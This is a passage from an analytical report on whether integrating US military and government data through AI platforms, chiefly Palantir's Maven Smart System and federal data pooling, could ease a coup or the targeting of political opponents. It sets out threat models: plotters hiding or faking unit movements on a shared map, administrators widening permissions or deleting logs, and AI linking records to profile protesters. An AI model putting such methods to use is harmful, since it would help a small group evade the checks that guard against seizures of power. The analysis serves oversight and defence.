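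Each service then started its own project to fix this. Since 2020 the Army has run Project Convergence, a series of large field experiments in passing data between sensors, commanders and weapons. It now uses them to test a system called Next Generation Command and Control. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the system's four layers: radios and satellite links that move information, computers that store it, a common source of data, and the applications soldiers use. The Navy's Project Overmatch, also begun in 2020, is meant to let ships, aircraft and drones exchange data over whatever connection is available. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, which GAO described in 2023 as a secure network for sharing data from the field. According to ExecutiveGov, early plans included linking F-35 fighters to command centers and moving command software to the cloud.

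### One target, before and after

Suppose an Air Force drone films a missile launcher, and the best weapon to destroy it belongs to an Army rocket battery.

Before integration, an analyst had to notice the launcher, perhaps late in a 16-hour day of watching video. The analyst compared the sighting with other intelligence, some of it printed from terminals elsewhere, and someone typed the location into another system. Other staff checked where friendly troops and civilians were and looked for a weapon within range. A commander approved the strike, and staff sent the order to the battery over the Army's network. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon's AI targeting project, estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

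The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts these steps on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the process. An AI model finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms the label and selects the launcher as a target. The software lists nearby weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Once someone with authority has chosen a weapon, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

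The commander still decides and the battery's crew still fires, but far fewer people handle the target in between. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, so the reduction in staff may be smaller in combat.

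The Pentagon's claims about speed are harder to assess. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting "from days into seconds" in the war with Iran (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). In the same testimony, he said that coordinating targets in the Middle East now took hours instead of weeks. He may have been measuring different steps, but he gave no data for either claim.

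US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets in advance, and several commanders can approve strikes at once, so the average does not mean that anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds.

### Who uses Maven and who runs it

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have AI search drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.

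Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Its users include the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, as well as the combatant commands, parts of the intelligence agencies and NATO allies. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps extended access from selected units to every command, but Marines still get accounts only on networks they already have permission to use (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

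On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, meaning a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop obtained the memorandum and reported on it in *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Under the memorandum, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, takes over Maven's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, headed by Emil Michael, takes over the power to authorise the system's security. Feinberg also asked Michael to consider putting Maven under a new office for CJADC2 as a whole.

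This change concentrates control of the platform more than it concentrates legal authority. CDAO has no authority to order a strike, but its staff will administer the software that many commanders use to order them. Before March, two organisations with different superiors shared that work.

It is less clear how much Palantir itself can change. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned software that Palantir developed, while Stanley has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Suppliers of software as a service usually maintain and update it themselves. If Palantir does so here, one of its engineers might be able to alter what commanders in several services see. Palantir referred DefenseScoop's questions about Maven to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. A former senior defense official told the outlet that such a fast transition had probably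 left security flaws.

Maven's language models now come from more than one company. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), staff have used ChatGPT and Grok since the Pentagon removed Claude, but they access both through Palantir's software.

### How far the services have joined up

Pentagon leaders announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 in February 2024 (Demarest 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the services were still working largely in isolation and had no shared way to measure progress (Stars and Stripes 2025). Combatant commands told GAO that they did not know which projects to prioritise.

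One cause is that the services control their own money. The Washington Times (2026) describes a prototype for coordinating attacks across the services that languished after trials with Indo-Pacific Command. The Pentagon's research office had developed it but could not make any service pay for it. The description fits the Joint Fires Network, which puts targeting data and strike tasks from different services on a common layer. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026) reports that an office in the Department of the Air Force has led the network since October 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all three military departments objected when GAO proposed letting the Pentagon's technology chief see the services' research budgets in advance. They said further limits would "restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree".

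Even the Army has not settled on one product. It is fielding software from Anduril, a weapons and software company, in its 4th Infantry Division and from Lockheed Martin in its 25th, though it wants both to have access to the same data. After a large experiment in California in July 2026, senior officials said the Army was ready to field the system more widely, according to Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2, Details Successes, Challenges From Largest Experiment*. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Equipping the first division cost over $1 billion, and GAO found in August 2026 that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor a full cost estimate for reaching that goal.

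The Army's budget also helps explain the slow pace. Of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for the system in fiscal 2026, about 89 percent was for communications and computing equipment, and only $140 million was for the common data source. Installing equipment, such as a new radio in every truck, takes longer than deploying software, which can spread across a department in months, as Maven has.

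The Pentagon wants to join the services' networks faster. It planned to spend about $240 million on its joint command software in fiscal 2026 and has requested more than $2 billion for 2027, including over $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven. The budget documents describe a change from "fragmented deployments" to shared tools for the whole department. But when DefenseScoop (2026) asked in August how far the combatant commands had integrated, a Pentagon official did not answer directly.

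Maven therefore gives many headquarters a shared view, but much of the equipment that would carry their orders to units still belongs to the services' separate systems. Someone who captured Maven in 2026 could probably mislead many staff officers but could not use it to direct most of the armed forces.

### Seeing a unit and commanding it

The services were never independent of one another in the way that states are. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, orders normally run from the president to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commanders. Some of the 11 combatant commands are responsible for a region and others for a task such as transport. The Army, Navy and Air Force recruit, train and equip the forces that these commanders use. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president and can pass on orders but does not command troops. The president already had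 the legal authority to use several services together.

Sharing data does not extend anyone's authority. A Marine officer who can see an Army battery on Maven's map has no right to order it to fire. But the software has to implement legal authority as permissions that determine which accounts can view a unit, propose a strike, approve it or send the order. If those permissions are too broad, or an administrator changes them, an order from someone without authority could look genuine to the crew that receives it.

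Integration helps some plotters more than others. A president mainly gains a wider view of what units are doing. Stanley told Congress, under the heading "Unified Command from the White House to the Warfighter", that Maven gives the same picture to everyone from the "forward-deployed operator" to the president. Like DiNapoli's presidential model, Maven could show who was slow to carry out an unlawful order. Presidents have long been able to follow individual operations by video, but watching every unit at once would have taken a large staff.

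A combatant commander who turned against the government could use Maven, which shows the positions and capabilities of friendly forces, to see which loyal units were close enough to intervene. Hiding a troop movement from the shared map, or showing a false one, might also help. Soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so if the map showed most of the army already moving with the plotters, the rest could decide to join them.

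Both kinds of plotter would benefit from needing fewer people. If everyone who handles an unlawful strike order has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, someone among 2,000 people will almost certainly do so, but with 20 people the chance falls to about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). This is a simplification, since real staff influence one another, most of the 2,000 in Iraq would have seen only a fragment of any one strike, and a smaller team might understand the whole order better. Even so, a change made for efficiency can remove most of the people who might have objected.

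Crews remain a check as long as weapons need them, because they can refuse orders. The Pentagon is developing systems that could reduce that need. Stanley's testimony describes Swarm Forge, a project to develop semi-autonomous drone swarms, and an initiative with European Command to use AI agents in the headquarters. If agents prepared a strike and drones carried it out, the few people who approved it might be the only ones able to refuse.

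### What the shared view gives defenders

Integration also makes a plot more visible. Hundreds of people can view the same Maven data at once, including officers in other services and sometimes allies. If an armored column headed for Washington instead of a training range, mainly its own headquarters would once have known. On a shared map, an officer in another command might see the column and alert others. A loyal commander could also use Maven to find the rebels and organize a response. If the services' networks were separate, this might take hours that the defenders did not have.

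Orders sent through software can leave better records than spoken ones. A log could record who selected a target, who approved it and what information they had. Investigators could use it to establish whether a commander had ignored an objection. Plotters could avoid the log by using telephones or meeting in person, but they would lose the speed that made the system useful.

These advantages also depend on permissions. An administrator might restrict a map to a few accounts, and secret operations are an ordinary reason to do so. More than 100,000 users cannot serve as witnesses if none of them can see the relevant units. The people who run the system may also be able to delete its logs, as on USAi.

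Joining the networks therefore makes a small mutiny inside one service easier to detect and suppress. But it helps a plot by people at the top of the chain of command, or by those who administer the platform, because they can see more themselves and restrict what everyone else sees.

### The troops that governors command

The National Guard is the one large part of the armed forces that is normally outside the president's chain of command. Each state's Guard answers to its governor unless the president federalizes it (calls it into federal service). In October 2025 Trump federalized members of the Illinois National Guard against Governor JB Pritzker's wishes, saying that Chicago needed troops to control protests and protect immigration facilities (Michigan Public, 2025).

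Trump relied on a law that lets presidents call up the Guard when they cannot execute federal law with "the regular forces". On 23 December the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had probably exceeded it, according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces" (Roll Call, 2025), which the Court thought probably referred to the regular military. A president would therefore need some authority to use the military to execute the laws in that state before calling up the Guard, and the government had not identified any.

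This was an emergency order, not a final decision, as *Supreme Court Blocks A National Guard Deployment To Illinois* (2025) explains. The order did not settle what a president could do under the Insurrection Act, a separate set of laws that allows the use of troops inside the country in some circumstances.

*Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment*, by Wise and Fischer, reports that by the time of the ruling, judges had also blocked deployments in Los Angeles, Memphis and Portland. A judge had blocked one in Washington, D.C., too, but an appeals court suspended that decision. The capital, which is the most useful city to hold in a coup, has no governor, and the president commands its Guard directly.

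The Illinois case shows that a separate chain of command can delay a president long enough for courts to act. More than 300 troops stayed off Chicago's streets, and 200 sent by Texas's governor went home in November after weeks of waiting. But the protection was incomplete, because the appeals court let Trump keep the Illinois troops under federal control while barring him from deploying them, according to California Insider's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s Deployment of National Guard to Chicago*. Pritzker could not command those troops in the meantime. The Texas contingent also shows that a president may get troops from a friendly governor when an unfriendly one refuses to supply them.

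Maven is now spreading to the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon body that coordinates with the states' forces, and the 2027 budget request includes command software for the bureau. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, also plans to expand its use of Maven. Shared maps would help during a hurricane, when state and federal troops work side by side. In a dispute over an unlawful deployment, however, a governor's officers might be relying on software whose accounts the Pentagon controls. Federal commanders could see where the state's units were and might be able to cut off the state's access. The governor would still have the legal right to command those units but could lose the best means of doing so. A state that kept its own radios, maps and contact lists would be better protected, but it would have to maintain equipment it seldom needed.

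### Access rules and approvals

The Pentagon's published rules favor sharing. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) told the services to list their data, and how to access it, at every level of classification. CDAO can direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with a valid purpose", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Anyone who refuses must justify the refusal to Michael's research and engineering office within seven days. This rule makes sense in a war, when withholding data can get people killed, but it also means that the office hears appeals about data for the systems it is responsible for expanding.

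Another team in the same office can waive non-statutory requirements that slow down AI, according to Air University. Approval steps that exist only in department policy may therefore be easy to remove, and Congress would have to write the important ones into law to keep them from being waived.

To judge the risk of capture, Congress or another outside reviewer would need to know several things that the Pentagon has not made public:

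- **Orders:** whether an account in one command can send a strike order to another command's units, and whether the receiving crew can confirm it through a separate channel.
- **Approvals:** how many people must approve a strike, and whether the software enforces that number even when the order comes from the White House.
- **Administrators:** who can create an approver's account or change what a user sees, and whether a second office has to agree.
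- **Vendor access:** whether Palantir's engineers can make such changes on classified networks without a government official's approval.
- **Records:** who keeps the logs, and whether an inspector general or a congressional committee can read them without asking the commanders involved.
- **The Guard:** whether a governor's troops keep their access if the state refuses a federal request.

Written answers would only partly settle the matter, because staff under pressure share passwords and skip steps. Inspectors could also run an exercise in which an account without the proper authority sends an order to units from three services, some connected through Maven and some on their own systems. They would record how many units began to carry it out and how long it took someone to challenge it. If the connected units obeyed faster and questioned the order less than the others, integration would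 be weakening a check that the law relies on. If they caught the unauthorized order sooner because more people could see it, the shared network would be protecting the chain of command.

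## Federal data pooling and the states and cities that refuse to share

A president might want the records that states hold about their residents, as well as the National Guard troops that governors normally command. States issue driver's licenses, keep the voter rolls and decide who gets food aid. Cities run cameras that photograph passing cars. The federal government has tax returns, Social Security files and immigration records of its own.

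A model can act against people only where it can find them and link the records that different offices hold on them. Suppose a faction wants to identify the organizers of a protest. A camera shows that a car stopped nearby on three evenings, but the plate number alone doesn't identify the owner. The state's vehicle register supplies the owner's name and address, a tax return the employer, and a benefits file the names of the owner's children. Investigators have always been able to build such a profile of a few suspects. AI could let a small team do it for every car the camera recorded, as long as the team has the vehicle register and the files have enough details in common to match them.

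Sania and colleagues compare six AI systems, including Flock Safety's license plate readers. They list centralizing administrative data for policing and political punishment as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices.

### What federal law lets agencies link

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, a few months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate. The act forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's record without written consent, with some exceptions. Staff may show a record to colleagues in the same agency who need it for their work. An agency may also send it elsewhere for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the reason for collecting it. Agencies write and publish their own lists of routine uses, so the rule does more to disclose plans for sharing data than to prevent them. Agencies can also interpret the exception for colleagues broadly. In June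 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over whether they needed them continued.

In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare whole databases, for example to find people who draw benefits while earning a federal salary. The agencies must first sign an agreement that states their legal authority, the savings they expect, the data they will compare and when they will destroy it. They must also verify a match and give the person a chance to reply before cutting off a benefit. Some law enforcement and tax matches are exempt.

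The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion* (2026) shows a limit to these rules. The Agriculture Department wanted states' food-aid records and acknowledged that it planned to compare them with other federal data. Judge Maxine Chesney, who found no earlier case on the point, concluded that the department needed a matching agreement to compare the records with another agency's, but not to collect them. A department can therefore collect records first and make the agreement for each comparison later.

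### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to pool much more of their data. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) presents this as a way to cut duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. Agency heads must authorise staff to share and consolidate unclassified records within and between agencies. They must also obtain "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, even where a private company stores it.

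An executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act or the tax code. *H.R. 6749* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a bill to write the order into law, went to a House committee that December.

There is a reasonable case for pooling, because an agency that sees only its own files may keep paying someone who has died or who claims the same benefit in two states. In *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the White House promises "full and prompt access" for officials looking for such waste. POGO, a watchdog group that investigates federal agencies, replies that the order goes against good data security practice and helps deportation at the expense of privacy. Both can be right, since a linked file can reveal both a duplicate payment and the home address of someone the government wants to arrest.

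### Tax and health records in court

Tax returns have the strongest protection, because Congress tightened the rules after Nixon's abuses. But in July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. According to Raymond's *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026), the law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer. Yet the IRS procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records before a judge stopped it.

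A three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld that November 2025 ruling on 8 September 2026, according to Bramwell's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (2026). The order is a preliminary injunction, as Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* notes, so the case is not over. The administration argued that the block hindered law enforcement, but Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that this was a complaint for Congress. She also objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". Unlike the audits Nixon wanted and IRS leaders refused, the 2025 procedure did not require anyone at the IRS to look at an individual taxpayer's file.

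Health and welfare records have had less protection. In December 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, allowed immigration officials to use addresses and other basic details from Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. He found that an immigration statute authorised this, but kept medical information off limits for the time being. A New York judge later refused to block the federal health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. Immigration officials who are denied an address from one database may therefore be able to get it from another.

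### How far the Constitution lets states refuse

A president can replace an IRS commissioner who refuses to share files, but the anti-commandeering doctrine protects state officials from orders to carry out federal programs.

The leading case is *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on gun buyers. Justice Scalia, quoting Madison's phrase "double security", warned that federal power would grow immeasurably if Washington could use the police of all 50 states at no cost to itself. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the doctrine to prohibitions. Congress had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, and the Court held that Congress cannot stop a state legislature from passing a law, just as it cannot order one to pass a law. The cases suggest that a city's police need not search their cameras for ICE, and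 that a state may forbid them to do so.

Data is a harder case than labor. In *Printz*, the Court expressly left open whether Congress may require states merely to provide information. Three years later, in *Reno v. Condon*, it unanimously upheld federal limits on how states disclose driver records, so Congress can regulate state databases to some extent. A 1996 law forbids states to stop their employees from sharing a person's immigration status with federal authorities. Since *Murphy*, several trial judges have found that law unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court in New York accepted compliance with it as a condition of a grant.

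Washington can also get the data by attaching conditions to federal money, without commanding anyone to share it. Congress may set such conditions as long as they are clear and not coercive. Trump's March 2025 order on elections told the attorney general to consider withholding grants from states that refused to sign information-sharing agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Benson* (2026). Courts have often blocked such pressure. *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit Rules* (Higham, 2026) reports that judges in 2025 stopped the administration from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in exchange for transport and homeland security grants, and that the administration later dropped its appeals. *Judge halts Trump administration efforts to impose conditions on SNAP* (Casey, 2026) describes a June injunction against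 new conditions on food-aid money, including one on immigration. But states had to sue each time, and a poorer state may not want to risk losing the money while it waits for a ruling.

Federal agencies can also subpoena state data. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that Drug Enforcement Administration subpoenas for Oregon's prescription database overrode a state law that required a court order first. Agencies can also buy data that they cannot demand. In *American Dragnet* (2022), Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology estimated that ICE could locate three in four American adults through utility records, which data brokers had compiled from people's accounts. A state that refuses to release drivers' addresses does not block access to those records.

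The simplest way for federal agencies to get a city's data is for a local officer to help voluntarily. The anti-commandeering doctrine protects the city's right to refuse but doesn't require it to refuse.

### The fight over food-aid records

In May 2025 the Agriculture Department demanded that states hand over records on everyone who had applied for or received food aid since January 2020, including names, Social Security numbers and home addresses. The federal government funds this aid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but states decide who qualifies and keep the applications. By the Justice Department's count, 28 jurisdictions complied promptly.

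A coalition of 21 states and the District of Columbia sued. The Agriculture Department threatened to withhold up to $338 million a quarter from California and $134 million from Illinois. Nevada, a coalition member, had already handed over its records. Judge Chesney blocked the cuts for the others in October 2025. The next month the department made a new demand that also covered immigration status, income and assets. Chesney ruled for the states again in February 2026.

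Chesney's reasoning protects states less than the result suggests. The SNAP statute gives the department access to these records only under security terms that it and the state have agreed on. The department's draft terms would have let it share the data with bodies the statute excludes. But she also held that states cannot refuse reasonable terms, and that the department is entitled to copy the records, not just inspect them. If the department wrote narrower terms, the states might have to hand over the records.

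The Justice Department also sued Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania for the SNAP data on 29 June 2026, each in a federal court in that state. A California judge declined in August to stop those suits, according to Mealey's *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026). The Michigan judge then paused the suit there so that the California court could rule first, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*.

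The federal government argues that taxpayers fund the benefits and should be able to check them. The Justice Department says data from the states that complied point to billions of dollars a year in overpayments and fraud. The Agriculture Department also wants to examine complete files instead of samples chosen by the states. That is a fair request from an auditor, because a state could choose a sample that makes it look good, and samples rarely catch someone who claims benefits in two states.

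States reply that they already look for fraud. Pennsylvania's human services department told WHYY that the state belongs to a national clearinghouse that detects claims in more than one state, and that it runs more than ten checks on each application, including one on citizenship (*Judge protects Pennsylvania — for now — from federal reprisal in food-stamp dispute*). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) argued that the federal government's own findings contradicted its claim to need the data to prevent fraud. The Illinois Attorney General's Office stressed that federal officials had announced plans to use the records for purposes unrelated to benefits, and Chesney had found such plans in the federal department's published notice.

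The dispute over fraud could probably be settled with less data. To find duplicate claims, auditors need the benefits paid and a coded version of each Social Security number, and could ask for a full file only when two records match. They don't need every recipient's address and immigration status in one place, which is the data a faction would find most useful.

### The fight over voter rolls

The Justice Department has had even less success in court with voter rolls. It demanded unredacted lists, with birthdates, driver's license numbers and Social Security numbers, from 49 states and the District of Columbia. At least 18 states complied, according to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), an article in Democracy Docket, a news site whose founder represents Democrats in election cases. The department sued 30 states and the District.

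By 13 October 2026, trial judges had dismissed 26 of the Justice Department's 31 suits on the merits, Oklahoma had settled by agreeing to hand over its voter list, and four suits were pending. No court had ruled for the department, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *DOJ Lawsuits Seeking States' Sensitive Voter Data* (2026). ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) found that Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the 26 judges, and that Trump had appointed eight of those 12.

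These rulings concerned the wording of election statutes more than the constitutional rights of states. In the first appeal, over Michigan's voter list, the department relied on a 1960 civil rights law that requires election officials to keep, and show on demand, records that "come into" their possession. The appeals court reasoned that Michigan's officials had made the list rather than come into possession of it, just as a baker comes into possession of flour and eggs but makes the cake. The court refused in August to rehear the case, according to the State of Michigan's *Federal Court Denies Request to Rehear Dismissal of DOJ Lawsuit* (2026). The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could amend the 1960 law to cover voter lists.

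The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded before the argument that the law already covered them. Such opinions can bind federal employees but not Michigan's secretary of state, who could act on a different reading of the law until a court decided which reading was correct.

Some states gave the Justice Department the voter lists it had asked for. Homeland Security ran those lists through SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration and citizenship status, and the Justice Department arranged to share them with ICE's investigative arm. Participating states agreed to remove, within 45 days, voters whom the Justice Department had flagged as ineligible.

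Linking records on this scale can produce mostly false matches even when the tool is accurate. Suppose a state has five million registered voters, 500 of whom are not citizens, and its system catches 99 percent of the noncitizens but wrongly flags one citizen in a thousand. The system will flag about 495 noncitizens and 5,000 citizens, so about nine in ten of the people it flags will be entitled to vote. Officials could correct this by checking each case, but a faction that wanted fewer opponents on the rolls might not check.

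On 9 October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the whole program in a suit by the advocacy group Common Cause and individual voters. She found that the program had already removed citizens from the rolls and barred the department from using the lists it had collected for it. On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court rejected a last-minute federal request in the separate dispute over California's rolls, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026).

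Resistance within a state can also fail because state officials hand over the data. In Nebraska, opponents sued to keep the state's voter list from the Justice Department. The secretary of state handed over the list while the case was pending, and the state supreme court then dismissed the suit as moot, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative.

### Closing driver records to immigration agencies

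Driver records connect a plate or a face to a name and address. New York's Green Light Law of 2019 lets residents get a license regardless of immigration status and forbids the motor vehicle department from giving records to immigration agencies without a judge's order. Homeland Security retaliated in February 2020 by barring New Yorkers from programs that speed travelers through airports and borders, but lifted the ban that July. The Justice Department sued over the law in February 2025, and a federal judge dismissed the case that December.

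A state can also share these records without its officials fully realizing it. Police across the country query one another's driver files through Nlets, a network that the states own. In November 2025, 40 Democratic members of Congress warned governors that ICE was using it to search driver records, and that few state officials understood how the sharing worked. They said Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York and Washington had recently restricted ICE's access. Such a restriction can be a technical setting that blocks queries from particular agencies, but it doesn't stop a police officer elsewhere from running the search and passing on the result.

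### How plate data reached federal agents

License plate readers show most clearly how data can reach federal agencies even when a state or city refuses to share it. They photograph passing cars, use AI to read the plates, and store the time and place of each sighting. Flock Safety supplies them to thousands of local police departments. Each department can let particular departments, its whole state, or any police force in Flock's national network search its cameras. A department that wants to search the national network has to open its own cameras to it, so officers who want help finding a stolen car also have a reason to share records of everyone else's movements.

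Several states have limited this sharing. California's attorney general says a 2015 state law allows it only with other public agencies in the state. Since 2024 Illinois has barred police from sharing plate data to help other states enforce abortion or immigration laws. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 requires police to delete most records after 21 days and limits who can receive them.

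These limits did not keep federal agents out. In May 2025, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on the search log of the police in Danville, Illinois. A national search leaves an entry in the log of every department it reaches, so Danville's log included searches from across the country. More than 4,000 had an apparent immigration purpose or were favors to federal agencies. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but it could ask an officer who had an account to run a search.

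That October, University of Washington researchers found that at least eight police departments in their state had opened their Flock data directly to the Border Patrol, which also appeared to have searched the data of at least ten others that had not explicitly agreed. In Illinois, the secretary of state had announced in August that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to the state's cameras during a pilot program. Flock then paused its federal pilots.

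Cities responded in different ways:

| City | Date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Let its plate reader program expire |
| Evanston, Illinois | August 2025 | Ended its contract after the state's findings |
| Oak Park, Illinois | August 2025 | Voted to end its contract |
| Denver, Colorado | October 2025 | Kept the cameras, with new limits on outside access |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | December 2025 | Ended its contract after Flock installed two cameras without permission |
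| Mountain View, California | February 2026 | Turned off its cameras after finding that outside agencies had searched them without permission |

Mountain View's police had believed their settings kept federal agencies out of their license plate data, but an audit found that a nationwide search setting had been on for several months of 2024. In El Cajon, the police chose to share plate data with other states, and California's attorney general sued the city in October 2025.

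A city that ends its contract stops its own cameras from recording, but drivers also pass through other cities. Suppose a driver passes cameras belonging to 20 police departments, each with an independent 10 percent chance of sharing with federal agents. The chance that at least one shares is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Private companies also run cameras, including some on the tow trucks that repossess cars, and limits on what police may share don't necessarily apply to those companies.

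### Bulk files, single searches and audit logs

Refusing to share has worked best at protecting complete files. In late 2026, most of the states that the Justice Department sued had still not handed over their unredacted voter lists, and most members of the food-aid coalition had not handed over their records. The federal government may be able to buy many of the addresses from brokers, but brokers cannot easily supply a complete, current file of who receives food aid or which license number belongs to which voter. Without that information, a model would have to match people by name and address and would make more mistakes.

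Refusing to share data does far less to protect a particular person. An agent looking for one journalist can ask a friendly officer to look up a license plate, buy an address from a broker and try another federal database. If each search takes five minutes, searching for a thousand people would take one officer about two working weeks. Searching for a million would take 40 officers a full year and leave a million log entries. Separate records make mass targeting slower and easier to notice, but a faction with a short list of opponents could probably still find them.

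A state that keeps its records also forces federal officials to win a ruling before they get them, so a slow court helps the state. Once a federal agency has the records, the people in them are the ones who need a ruling, and they need it before the agency passes the records on. In the tax case, the ruling took four months and came after ICE had received 47,289 records. An order to stop using data is also harder to check than a refusal to hand it over, because a copy may remain on someone's computer.

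Data is most secure when police don't keep it, and New Hampshire requires them to delete license plate reads within three minutes unless the plate matches a wanted vehicle. Detectives therefore lose much of the technology's value, because they can't look back through plate reads after a crime.

Where police keep the data, audit logs could show how much of it a refusal to share keeps from federal agencies. A useful log would record the officer, the time, the reason for the search, the cameras searched and any outside agency that requested it. Auditors could then compare immigration-related searches before and after a state bans them. If in-state searches fell but out-of-state searches of the same cameras rose, the ban would have moved the searches elsewhere. If both fell and federal agencies bought more data from brokers, the ban would have made the information more expensive for them without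 cutting off their access.

Officers can write a misleading reason for a search, however. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman and wrote in the log that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the end of her pregnancy. If the officer had written "missing person" instead of a candid reason, an auditor would have had to read the case file to discover the investigation.

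## What past takeovers show about divided forces and divided governments

States that keep their records from Washington, like agencies that run their own AI, rely on the old idea that a small group will struggle to take over a government if other people control enough of it. Political scientists have tested it on armies, because rulers who fear a coup have often divided their forces to prevent one.

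### Keeping armed forces apart

A ruler who uses counterbalancing keeps a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force alongside the regular army, so that one force can resist a coup by another. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says that to counterbalance the army, the extra force must report to the government outside the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters would try to seize. The US Army, Navy and Air Force don't counterbalance one another in this sense, because all three take orders through the defense secretary.

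De Bruin (2021) compiled a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, recording who commanded, staffed and equipped each one and where it was deployed. Many earlier studies looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing saved them. De Bruin also included rulers who fell, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021).

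*Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the regular army with other security forces. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin thinks new forces anger the regular army. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she could not rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. Attempts became more likely after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but not after they created presidential guards or militarised police.

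De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, to find out why counterbalancing works. It may make plotting harder, because commanders of separate forces seldom meet and would attract attention if they did. Or members of a presidential guard may have their own reason to resist a coup, since a new regime would see them as a threat and might disband them. She found much more evidence for the second explanation.

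De Bruin's cases suggest that the number of separate bodies a plotter would have to win over matters less than whether at least one of them has something to lose and the means to resist. This fits poorly with the usual case for spreading AI across government, which stresses the number of bodies. It is closer to Madison's idea that officials will defend the powers of their own office. Ten agencies with separate chatbots and no stake in the outcome would add little protection.

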